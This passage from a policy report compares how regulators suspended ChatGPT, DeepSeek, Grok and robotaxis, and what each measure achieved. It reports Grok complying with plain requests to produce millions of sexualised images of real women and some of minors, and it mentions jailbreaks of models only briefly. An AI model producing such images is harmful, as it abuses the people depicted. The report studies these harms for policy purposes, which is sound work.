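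7. ask all users in Italy their age and turn away minors;
8. submit a plan for proper age verification by 31 May, and start carrying it out by 30 September;
9. run an information campaign in the main Italian media by 15 May, with content agreed with the Garante.

The first seven were due by 30 April, and the ban would lift as soon as OpenAI met them. OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had done so, and ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023) announced the return that evening.

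The Garante accepted fairly weak compliance from OpenAI. The company said it was still researching how to correct false statements, and offered an email address and a form in the meantime. The age check relied on the date of birth users entered, and teenagers could use ChatGPT if they said they had a parent's consent. None of the nine conditions required OpenAI to retrain the model, so ChatGPT could still make false statements about people in Italy when it returned.

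The last two conditions, age verification and an information campaign, caused more trouble. OpenAI eventually hired Yoti to verify ages, partly by estimating them from selfies. For the information campaign, it offered a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, along with advertisements in two papers, a web page and a planned video. The Garante objected strongly that it had not agreed to any of this beforehand.

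Italy's ban on ChatGPT quickly changed the service, including for users outside Italy. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* lists among OpenAI's measures a form that let all European users keep their conversations out of training. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), which is generally critical of European enforcement, says the ban led to concrete changes that OpenAI would not have made voluntarily.

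OpenAI also had an easier negotiation than Anthropic did in 2026. Within twelve days of the order, OpenAI had a written list of requirements and a deadline, while Anthropic had to find out through talks with several agencies what kind of fix they would accept. This is partly because a regulator can specify a privacy notice much more easily than a model that nobody can jailbreak.

### Measured effects on Italian users

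*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, 2023) examines how Italy's sudden ChatGPT ban affected coding output. It uses hourly data on more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code, and compares the change in Italian users' output with the change among users in other European countries over the same days. Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered.

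They also studied Google searches and use of Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. They compared Italy with a weighted combination of other countries whose figures had closely matched Italy's before the ban. Use of tools for getting around internet blocks rose significantly in Italy, which may explain why the developers recovered so fast.

The 50% figure is surprisingly large for a product that was only four months old and that many programmers had not yet adopted. In a later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Kreitmeir and Raschky studied more than 36,000 GitHub users and measured the quality as well as the quantity of their work. Less experienced Italian users briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced users became less productive on routine tasks. The two papers are good evidence that the ban briefly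 disrupted people's work and that many of them evaded it, but they don't support the claim that losing ChatGPT halved Italian programmers' output.

### The fine and the Court of Rome

The Garante continued its inquiry after ChatGPT returned. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million for failing to notify it of the March 2023 breach, training models without first identifying a legal basis, giving people poor information, failing to check users' ages and not carrying out the agreed campaign. It also ordered a new six-month campaign.

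A court in Rome annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. OpenAI had made ten arguments, and Judge Damiana Colla decided the case on the first alone, that the wrong regulator had fined it (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with its European base in one member state answers mainly to that state's regulator for processing that affects several countries. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the ban, and the Irish regulator recognised it as OpenAI's base in February 2024. Colla held that the Garante should then have sent the case to Ireland, because the Garante had not yet reached a final decision.

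Lawyers disagree about what happens to the alleged violations. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) assumes that the case will move to Ireland. *Establish, Then Escape?* argues that Ireland may have no authority over conduct that ended before OpenAI had a base there, in which case nobody can punish it. In the judgment, Colla explained why the Garante had lost but not how Ireland could take over a case about conduct that had already ended. As of March 2026, no other European regulator had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period. The Garante does not appear to have announced an appeal.

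Colla did not review the 2023 ban because OpenAI had not challenged it in this case. Her reasoning gives no cause to doubt the ban, since she accepted that the Garante lawfully opened the penalty proceedings in January 2024, before Ireland had recognised OpenAI's base, and the ban was imposed ten months earlier.

The Garante would find it harder to stop ChatGPT today because it would normally have to work through the Irish regulator. However, Article 66 of the GDPR lets a national authority take urgent measures on its own territory for up to three months, which is longer than the four-week ban of 2023.

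### DeepSeek in Italy

In January 2025, millions of people downloaded a chatbot from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. On 28 January the Garante asked the two companies behind it what personal data they collected, from where, for what purpose and on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China. Its press release that day, *IA* (2025), mentioned a possible risk to the data of millions of people in Italy.

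The companies replied that they had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, had removed their app from Italian app stores, and were not subject to European privacy law. The Garante called this reply wholly insufficient (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). On 30 January, two days after first questioning them, it banned the companies from processing the data of people in Italy.

The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) lists the violations. The companies had not answered the Garante's main questions. Their privacy policy was available only in English and did not give a legal basis for each use of data. They stored the data in China, which the Garante considered a breach of the GDPR's security rules. They had also not appointed a representative in the EU. The Garante made all these findings itself, and could have made most of them by reading the privacy policy and the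 companies' letter.

This time the Garante called the ban "definitive", even though it described it as urgent and was still investigating. It listed no conditions for lifting the ban. The first order against ChatGPT had not listed any either, but the Garante set them after OpenAI agreed to talk. DeepSeek, by contrast, denied that the Garante had any authority over it.

The ban was still in force in March 2026, but Cross-Border Data Forum may have overstated its effect when it described DeepSeek as "effectively excluded from the Italian market". On the day of the order, the Garante found that people in Italy could still reach the chatbot's website and that existing users could log in. The order bound only the two companies and did not require internet providers to block the site.

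Since DeepSeek's model is free to download, as datenschutz notizen pointed out, people could also use it without DeepSeek's service. An Italian company that ran a copy on its own computers would send no data to China, so most of the Garante's objections would not apply to it. That is a good outcome for a privacy regulator, but if the Garante had been worried about something dangerous the model could do, the ban would have left that danger in place.

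### DeepSeek in South Korea

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission took a milder approach two weeks later. It found that DeepSeek had been passing user data to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and judged that fixing the problems properly would take considerable time. It therefore recommended that DeepSeek suspend the app, and DeepSeek agreed, according to Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information*. The commission did not order the suspension, so DeepSeek could have refused. The finding was the commission's own, although the media had raised some of the problems first (Asia Business Daily, 2025).

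DeepSeek had already appointed a local representative and admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean privacy law. The app disappeared from Korean app stores on 15 February 2025. The suspension blocked only new downloads, according to The Edge Malaysia's *New downloads of DeepSeek suspended in South Korea, data protection agency says* (2025), and the website stayed open. People who already had the app could keep using it, DW noted. The commission advised them not to enter personal information.

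In April the commission reported that DeepSeek had sent data to four companies in China and the United States without telling users or getting their permission, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). One of them, the ByteDance affiliate Volcano, received the text of users' prompts and details of their devices. DeepSeek said it used Volcano's cloud services to improve security and the user experience. The commission told DeepSeek that sending the prompts was unnecessary, and confirmed that the company had stopped doing so on 10 April.

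Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) gives the commission's estimate that the transfers may have affected about 1.5 million users, and reports that the app had about 50,000 users a day over one month. Since 50,000 multiplied by 30 is 1.5 million, the commission may have counted someone who used the app every day as 30 people. If so, the true number was probably much lower.

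The commission recommended that DeepSeek delete the prompts it had transferred and establish a legal basis for sending data abroad, The Express Tribune reported. In February the commission had said only that the app could return once it complied with privacy law. Downloads resumed on 28 April, a little over ten weeks after they stopped. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reported that DeepSeek had revised its privacy policy and published it in Korean, but had only partly accepted the recommendations.

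South Korea got more cooperation from DeepSeek than Italy did. Its regulator learned where the data was going and stopped the transfer of prompts, while existing users kept access to the service. This doesn't show that a recommendation works better than a ban, because DeepSeek was willing from the start to operate under Korean law but claimed that Italian law didn't apply to it.

### What a privacy regulator can examine

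A privacy regulator may ask what personal data a company holds, how it got them, whether it has a legal basis for using them, what it tells people, how well it protects the data and where it sends them. It can demand documents, order changes and stop the processing.

But the regulator doesn't ask about most of what makes a model dangerous. If Amazon had sent the Garante its report on Fable 5, the Garante would have found no obvious misuse of personal data to investigate, because Amazon's researchers gave the model open-source code and got repaired code back. It might instead have objected to Anthropic storing prompts for 30 days, and so weakened a safeguard against misuse.

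The territorial scope doesn't fit either. The Garante protects people in Italy by controlling what companies do with their data. A ban on processing Italian users' data would not stop a criminal in another country from using a model to attack an Italian hospital.

A lawyer could argue that the GDPR applies more broadly, because it requires companies to keep data secure and to assess serious risks to people's rights. A jailbreak that made a chatbot reveal other users' conversations would be a clear breach, but it would be much harder to apply those rules to one that helped someone write code to attack a power station.

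A government could still use privacy law as a pretext for suspending a dangerous model, because it can usually find something wrong with a chatbot's privacy notice. But the company would be entitled to reopen the service once it had fixed the notice, even if the model still had the dangerous capability.

The power to stop data processing works best when the problem is the data itself. In June 2024 the Irish regulator got Meta to pause its plan to train models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. The pause lasted nearly a year, and Meta added better notices and ways to object before it went ahead. In August 2024 the regulator went to court to stop X from using Europeans' posts to train its chatbot, Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. The Cross-Border Data Forum counts both as successes. In each case the regulator stopped the use of data it objected to without anyone losing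 access to a product.

Privacy law comes closest to controlling what a model produces when the output is about a real person. The Garante's complaint about false information is one example. Fake sexual images of identifiable women are a much more serious one, and in 2026 they led several governments to block Grok.

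## Blocks on Grok in 2026 after findings on sexualised images

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. Grok has its own website and app, and a public account on X. A user can reply to somebody's photograph, tag Grok and ask for a change, and Grok posts the altered picture in the same thread. In late December 2025, huge numbers of users began using Grok to undress people in photographs, mostly women.

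Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) point out in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that making and sharing a fake sexualised image of someone used to mean finding a tool, getting a photograph, producing the fake in private and then finding somewhere to post it. On X, a single reply tagging Grok replaced these steps.

*AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief from the European campaign group AI Forensics, reports that Grok complied with plain requests, without a jailbreak. Anthropic and the US government had argued over how much a bypass unlocked, but that question did not arise with Grok. Outsiders could also examine the evidence because Grok had posted it in public, whereas Amazon's report was unpublished.

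The number of images Grok posted jumped on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine, according to a New York Times analysis by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. xAI said nothing for days. Grok's account posted an apology for a sexualised image of two young girls, but a user had prompted the chatbot to write it, according to Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026).

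### What outsiders counted

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), written for AI Forensics and published on 5 January, gave the first large count of sexualised images from Grok. Bouchaud collected 20,000 images that Grok had generated between 25 December and 1 January, without selecting for content, and classified them with a Google model. About 53% showed people in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. A manual check of 100 images gave similar proportions. About 2% of the images showed people who looked 18 or younger, and among these Bouchaud found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire. The collection was not exhaustive, and it ended just as the surge in sexualised images began.

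Two larger estimates followed on 22 January. In one, Conger and colleagues estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexual images of women. They ran two AI models over 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to find women and the other to judge whether the image was sexual. Reviewers then checked a selection by hand.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British campaign group, estimated that 65%, or three million, of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok produced over eleven days were sexualised. It based this estimate on a random sample of 20,000 images, of which 12,995 were sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Red Hot Cyber reports that an OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-mini, classified the images.

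Much of the gap between 41% and 65% probably comes from definitions. The Times counted only women and estimated conservatively, while the CCDH included men and children and counted any picture of a person in revealing clothing, such as swimwear. The CCDH's three million would therefore include a picture made by a woman who asked Grok to change her bikini in her own holiday photograph. The group cautioned that it had not examined prompts or original photographs, or determined whether there was consent, according to Particle News' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*.

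The CCDH's most alarming figure, about 23,000 sexualised images of children, is extrapolated from 101 images in its sample, each standing for about 231 on X. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and even the low end would be appalling. Age is also hard to judge from a picture, and a model can easily mistake a 19-year-old for a 17-year-old. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, overstates the finding as "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse. The 23,000 is a central estimate, and the CCDH's definition of "sexualised" is not a legal test.

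Other counts are hard to reconcile with these. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* cites an estimate by Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, of about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute in the stream it watched on 31 December, compared with the CCDH's average of 190 sexualised images a minute. Firstpost (2026) reports that the forensics firm Peryton Intelligence found a peak of nearly 200,000 image requests on 2 January. That is less than half the Times's daily average of about 490,000 images, so Peryton was presumably counting something narrower.

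Researchers could do this work only because Grok replied in public, and X made it difficult. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* says X blocked research by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, into non-consensual sexual images. Musk had also sued the CCDH in 2023 over how it collected data from X for an earlier study. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January.

Far less is known about Grok's own website and app, where people generate images in private. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, but it isn't clear how typical those conversations were.

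### The blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia

On 10 January, Indonesia's Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs temporarily suspended access to Grok, making Indonesia the first country to do so, according to Reuters' *Indonesia temporarily blocks access to Grok over sexualized images* (2026). The ministry relied on Article 9 of a 2020 ministerial regulation, which requires online providers to ensure that their systems do not contain, facilitate or spread prohibited content. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs issued order suspending Grok* (2026) reports that the ministry called non-consensual sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights and told X to explain the harm Grok was causing.

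Indonesia restored access on 1 February, after X sent a written statement of its plans to improve the service and prevent misuse. Antara News' *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions* quotes a senior official, Alexander Sabar, who called this a "conditional normalization". The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026) reports that X said it had introduced several layers of protection, and that the government promised to keep verifying them.

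Malaysia gave more warning. The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission sent X and xAI notices on 3 and 8 January demanding technical and moderation safeguards. It cited section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998, which makes it an offence to send obscene or offensive material over a network. X's replies on 7 and 9 January relied mainly on user reports. Newswav's *MCMC temporarily restricts access to Grok AI in Malaysia* (2026) reports the commission's objection that this did nothing about "the inherent risks posed by the design and operation" of the tool. The objection was fair, because a victim can report an image only after Grok has posted it.

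The commission restricted access to Grok on 11 January (Digital Policy Alert, *Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission issued temporary access restriction against Grok*, 2026). It said the restriction would last until X had effective safeguards, particularly for content involving women and children, but it set no test for judging whether they were effective. It also appointed solicitors to begin legal proceedings.

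Malaysian officials met X's representatives on 21 January and lifted the restriction two days later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Communications and Multimedia Commission lifted temporary restriction on access to Grok application* (2026). The national news agency Bernama reported that the commission had considered X's explanations and its "initial confirmation" that the required measures were in place. Like Indonesia, Malaysia restored access largely on the basis of the company's assurances and promised to monitor the service.

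These are the best-documented blocks, though AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) refers to "several countries" banning Grok. The large estimates from the Times and the CCDH came out eleven days after Malaysia acted, so they can't have prompted either block. Bouchaud's was the only large count available before the blocks, and Malaysia had sent its first notice before it came out. Officials seem to have acted on press coverage and publicly visible images.

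### Investigations in Britain, Europe and California

Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, said he had not ruled out any option, including a ban on X itself, according to CyberScoop. Ofcom, the communications regulator, instead opened an investigation on 12 January under the Online Safety Act 2023. The act requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering it, and remove it quickly.

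According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It can't order a block itself, but in the most serious cases it can ask a court to make internet providers block a site. The court must find the block appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm.

By 14 October, Ofcom was still gathering evidence and had not issued even a provisional finding. It had narrowed the case to illegal content after X fixed a fault that let some unverified accounts see age-restricted pornography. Ofcom said this fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok.

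The European Commission told X on 8 January to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year. On 26 January it opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act (European Commission, 2026, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*). Articles 34 and 35 of the act require X to assess and reduce the systemic risks of its service (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*).

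The Commission seems to have a strong case on risk assessment. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and that one had classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X had to assess Grok even if X calls it a separate product, because Grok is either part of X or a related system. The Commission had not reached a decision when she wrote on 3 December.

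A decision against X might still not affect much of Grok. AI Forensics says the Digital Services Act does not currently cover Grok's own website and apps, which produced the most explicit material. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect at the start of December, but Vergnolle questions the value of new rules when regulators have yet to enforce the ones they already had.

California's attorney general opened an investigation into xAI on 14 January. It is unclear how far it has got.

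Malaysia's restriction lasted twelve days and Indonesia's about three weeks, while the British and European inquiries have taken most of a year without a ruling. Part of this delay comes from fair procedure, because Ofcom must show X its evidence and consider the company's reply before deciding. A reasoned decision could also guide other platforms, which a private assurance to a ministry can't do. But so far the people in the pictures have no finding from either inquiry that X broke the law.

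### What changed in Grok, and why

X first blamed users, warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it (TechSpot, 2026). It then changed the product twice.

On 8 January (9 January in some accounts), X limited Grok's image generation on its platform to paying subscribers. Verified users had previously made 22% of the images, according to AI Forensics, so the paywall could prevent most of the images without making Grok any safer for those who paid. Lawfare criticised Musk for charging for the feature instead of taking it offline while engineers fixed it.

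On 14 January X added technical restrictions and said it would no longer let anyone use Grok's account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. X did not extend the restrictions to Grok's own app or website.

AI Forensics found that the share of Grok's images on X that showed people in minimal attire fell from about half around New Year to under 10% by 13–14 January. The timing suggests that X had begun tightening the filters before it announced the change.

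The abuse continued. Between 19 February and 27 March, Fontana and colleagues collected two million public Grok conversations and examined 50,041 in which Grok had generated an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these, and a human annotator confirmed that in 1,526, about 3% of those examined, a user had explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok had complied. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person shown. The 3% isn't directly comparable with the CCDH's 65%, which used a much broader definition and counted images, not conversations. Nine users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases, so X could have prevented many of them by suspending a few accounts.

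The paywall came two days before the first block, so the blocks did not cause it. By the time the paywall was introduced, French authorities had opened an investigation, Malaysia had sent its first notice and Starmer had threatened a ban. Public anger alone probably achieved little, since Musk was still posting jokes about the images while women complained.

The second change is harder to explain because it came four days after Indonesia's block, three after Malaysia's, two after Ofcom opened its case and on the same day as California's announcement. The blocks may have led X to act sooner. But X changed Grok for everyone, when it could have restricted it only in Indonesia and Malaysia if those were its only concern. The threat of British fines, or of losing the British market, probably mattered at least as much. X had already announced its main fix when Malaysia and Indonesia accepted its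 assurances, so it is unclear what else their blocks achieved.

### Blocking a model inside a social network

Internet providers can block Grok's website, but they can't block Grok's account on X separately from the rest of X. Connections to X are encrypted, so a provider can see that a customer is using X but not which account the customer is talking to. To stop Grok on X, a government must get X to cooperate or block all of X.

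Cooperation would solve only part of the problem, because a national block restricts requests from one country and victims need protection from requests made anywhere. Even if X had ignored every image request from Malaysia, a user in Brazil could still have asked Grok to undress a woman in Penang, and her neighbours could have seen the result on X.

A network block is better suited to Grok's separate website and app, which X's January restrictions did not cover. On 22 January the Times reported that both still let users make sexual content in private. Malaysia lifted its restriction the next day. Unless X had made some further change for Malaysia, the commission restored access to a service that had not been fixed and that it could have kept blocking.

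Some users probably evaded the blocks, as many Italians seem to have done in 2023, but no comparable measurement for Grok appears to exist. It is also unknown how many people moved to other tools, though there is some indirect evidence from the United States. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) reports that posts rose on a 4chan board after Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which targets non-consensual intimate images. In a sample of the board's posts, 86% asked for AI-made sexual images of people. The rise faded and could be due to chance (p = 0.10), but the study gives no sign that the law reduced demand on that board.

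Blocking X outright would stop the public images from reaching most people in the country, but it would also cut those people off from everything else on X. By building Grok into X, xAI made the chatbot much more disruptive for a government to block. A British court would have to weigh that disruption before granting Ofcom a block, and as of October Ofcom had not said it would ask for one.

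## Driverless cars and product recalls: suspension where standards already exist

Unlike Ofcom, which would need a judge's permission to have X blocked in Britain, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can take a driverless car off the road on its own authority, because no company may run one in the state without a DMV permit. The legislature passed the underlying law in 2012, and the DMV adopted its first rules for cars with nobody at the wheel in 2018. The grounds on which the DMV stopped a robotaxi service in 2023 had been public for five years.

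### What a company must show

The DMV issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, for testing without one, and for deployment (ordinary use on public roads). The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) also regulates companies that carry passengers. In August 2026, for example, CPUC (2026) ruled on a new passenger safety plan from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, after the DMV approved the company's expansion.

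California's DMV rewrote its driverless car rules in April 2026. According to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the maker of a driverless car must now complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before applying to deploy it.

California DMV's *Order to Adopt* lists the other application requirements. The company must define the car's "operational design domain", meaning the roads, weather and other conditions in which it is designed to drive itself, and certify that it can't drive itself outside those conditions. It must also describe its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car poses no unreasonable risk of injury. To add another kind of road later, such as freeways, the company must apply again with an updated safety case and 25,000 more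 test miles.

The company does the testing and certifies the results itself. Officials can ask for more data and consult outside experts, but the rules don't require them to test the car. 50,000 miles is also a short distance for judging rare events. The United States has a little over one traffic death per 100 million miles, so a car a hundred times deadlier than a human driver would have roughly a 94% chance of finishing 50,000 miles without killing anyone.

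### Grounds and procedure for a suspension

The DMV normally gives a company 30 days' written notice before it suspends, revokes or restricts a permit. Its grounds include misleading information, failure to answer the department's questions, and good cause to think the cars pose an unreasonable risk. A company that asks within ten days gets a hearing before the order takes effect.

The DMV can act immediately if a company has misrepresented safety information, if the cars are under an open federal recall of their driving software, or if they pose an "imminent hazard". The companion rules on testing, in another California DMV *Order to Adopt*, define this hazard as a condition with a "substantial likelihood" of causing severe injury before officials can finish investigating. The DMV can therefore act without knowing all the facts, but it has told companies in advance how likely and serious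 the harm must be, whereas Lutnick had no comparable threshold to apply to Anthropic.

After an immediate suspension order, the company has five days to request a hearing, and the DMV must hold it within 21 days of the request. The order stays in force in the meantime. The DMV's director or a department employee conducts the hearing, so the review isn't independent. To get its permit back, the company explains how it has fixed the problem, and the DMV must lift the order once it is satisfied. The rules set no deadline for that decision.

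### Cruise, October 2023

In August 2023 the CPUC let Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, expand its San Francisco robotaxi operation to a round-the-clock commercial service. Within days its cars had blocked emergency responders, frozen at intersections and collided with a fire engine. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit at the time. The DMV considered either step too drastic and got Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily.

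On the evening of 2 October, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard but ran the pedestrian over. It stopped, then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath, travelling about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

Cruise met DMV and highway patrol officials the next day. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) says that the video the department saw ended at the first stop, and that Cruise did not disclose that the car had moved again. The DMV heard about the dragging from another government agency, asked for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, gave a more forgiving account in January 2024. It concluded that employees had meant to show the full video and that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it properly. It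 also found that nobody from Cruise had pointed out the dragging.

The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on 24 October, effective immediately. KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* reported that the company learned of the decision at 10:30 that morning. The DMV said it suspended the deployment permit because the cars were not safe for public operation and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with a safety driver, according to California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023).

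Misrepresentation seems the stronger of the two grounds if the DMV's account of the meeting is right. The safety ground rested on what one car did in one very unusual crash, and the DMV wrote only that Cruise's cars "may lack the ability" to respond safely. So even with a published standard, officials had to generalise from a single incident. They also had the full video for eleven days before they acted, which is a long time for an immediate suspension. But Cruise knew exactly which findings it had to answer and could have had a hearing within about three weeks.

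Cruise grounded its driverless cars everywhere within days, saying it wanted to earn back public trust (Hull and Welch, 2023, *GM’s Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*). It never regained its permit to operate without a human driver. General Motors announced in late 2024 that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, and Cruise confirmed in February 2025 that the service would not return. General Motors still uses Cruise's technology in a driver-assistance system for its ordinary cars.

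### Waymo, November 2026

The 2026 rules let the DMV impose partial restrictions, which it could not do when Cruise's cars began causing problems. It can now limit a fleet's size, hours, area or the types of road it uses, or require a person in the car.

It used these powers on 11 November 2026 to bar Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. Six days earlier, three of them had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars running a traffic break, in which officers drive slowly across the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind them. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

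Waymo had paused freeway rides nationwide in May after similar incidents, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars because a software fault could make them enter a closed construction zone and keep driving, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). Its recall report described more than a dozen such incursions. Freeway rides returned gradually from late July. A DMV spokesman told KQED, for *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that the November order was due to "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working, despite the earlier recall and software changes.

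*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the order covers Waymo's deployment and driverless testing permits, but only on freeways. Waymo can still carry passengers on city streets and test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel. The company then also stopped driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, which the DMV could not have required. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo said it wanted to evaluate its performance. Unlike Anthropic in June, Waymo could easily have separated the users covered by the order from everyone else, since it knows where its cars are. It presumably stopped elsewhere because the cars run similar software.

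Waymo says the Burlingame incident involved no injuries or collisions. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports the company's figures for more than 270 million driverless miles, which show 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers and 95% fewer causing serious injury. The MIT researcher Bryan Reimer cautioned her that the cars and software keep changing, so the older data may be for a different product. Even if the cars are much safer than human drivers overall, they could still be dangerous to road crews in freeway construction zones. Waymo opened freeway rides to California passengers only in November 2025, so most of the miles were probably on city streets.

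As of mid-November, the DMV had given no date for lifting the ban. It wants Waymo to show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

### How a compulsory vehicle recall works

Waymo's June recall went through the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency. A manufacturer that discovers a safety defect must report it and offer a remedy, and most recalls begin this way. If the manufacturer disagrees that there is a defect, the agency can force a recall under Title 49 of the U.S. Code:

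1. **Initial decision.** NHTSA investigates. If it concludes that a vehicle has a safety defect or breaks a federal standard, it notifies the manufacturer, gives the information behind the decision and publishes a notice.
2. **Chance to respond.** The manufacturer can present evidence and arguments that there is no defect, or that the defect doesn't affect safety. Other interested people can also comment.
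3. **Final order.** If the agency still finds a defect, it orders the manufacturer to notify owners and to repair or replace the vehicle or refund its price.
4. **Court enforcement.** If the manufacturer refuses, the government has to sue. The judge considers the evidence afresh, and the government must prove the defect.

Owners can usually keep driving a recalled car before it is repaired, but dealers may not sell a new one until they have fixed it. Software defects may be fixed very quickly. In October 2021, a test car from Pony.ai, another robotaxi developer, hit a road divider in California after rounding errors shut down its driving system. The company corrected the code and recalled three cars, and NHTSA accepted the correction as sufficient.

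### How a compulsory medical-device recall works

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can order a company to stop distributing a medical device before holding a hearing. Under section 518(e) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, it must first find a "reasonable probability" that the device would cause serious harm to health or death. The company must then stop distribution immediately and tell doctors and hospitals to stop using the device.

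Within ten days of the order, the company can have an informal hearing on whether the order was justified and whether the FDA should go further and require a recall. If the grounds are inadequate, the FDA must cancel the order. Otherwise it can amend the order to require a recall, with a timetable and progress reports.

Congress also made the FDA consider the harm a recall could do. The agency can't order a device recalled from individual patients, or from hospitals if removing it would be riskier than keeping it. A similar rule for AI models would have required officials in June to consider the hospitals and network defenders already using Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

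### What a general-purpose model lacks

The DMV could bar Waymo only from freeways because the permit system defines what a car is approved to do. A car can also detect fairly reliably whether it is on a freeway. Fable 5 had no list of approved uses, and a provider trying to block only dangerous hacking has to infer the purpose of each request. Still, Anthropic already sent some cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, so officials could have considered an order limited to cybersecurity work.

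Regulators can also measure how often a car fails by dividing crashes by miles, though this is harder than it sounds. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), notes that companies must report crashes but not mileage, and that Waymo is the only robotaxi operator that volunteers it. The researchers also had to exclude about a quarter of the reported crashes, which were duplicates, happened off public roads or weren't really crashes, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026).

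An official could count a model's successful jailbreaks per thousand attempts, but this would predict future failures much less well than a car's crash rate predicts future crashes. Most crashes are accidents, so past driving gives some idea of how many to expect. Attackers look for jailbreaks deliberately, and anyone who learns a reliable one can repeat it. A model with no known failures might therefore have thousands within days. Driverless cars have had a mild version of this problem. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised them by putting traffic cones on their bonnets.

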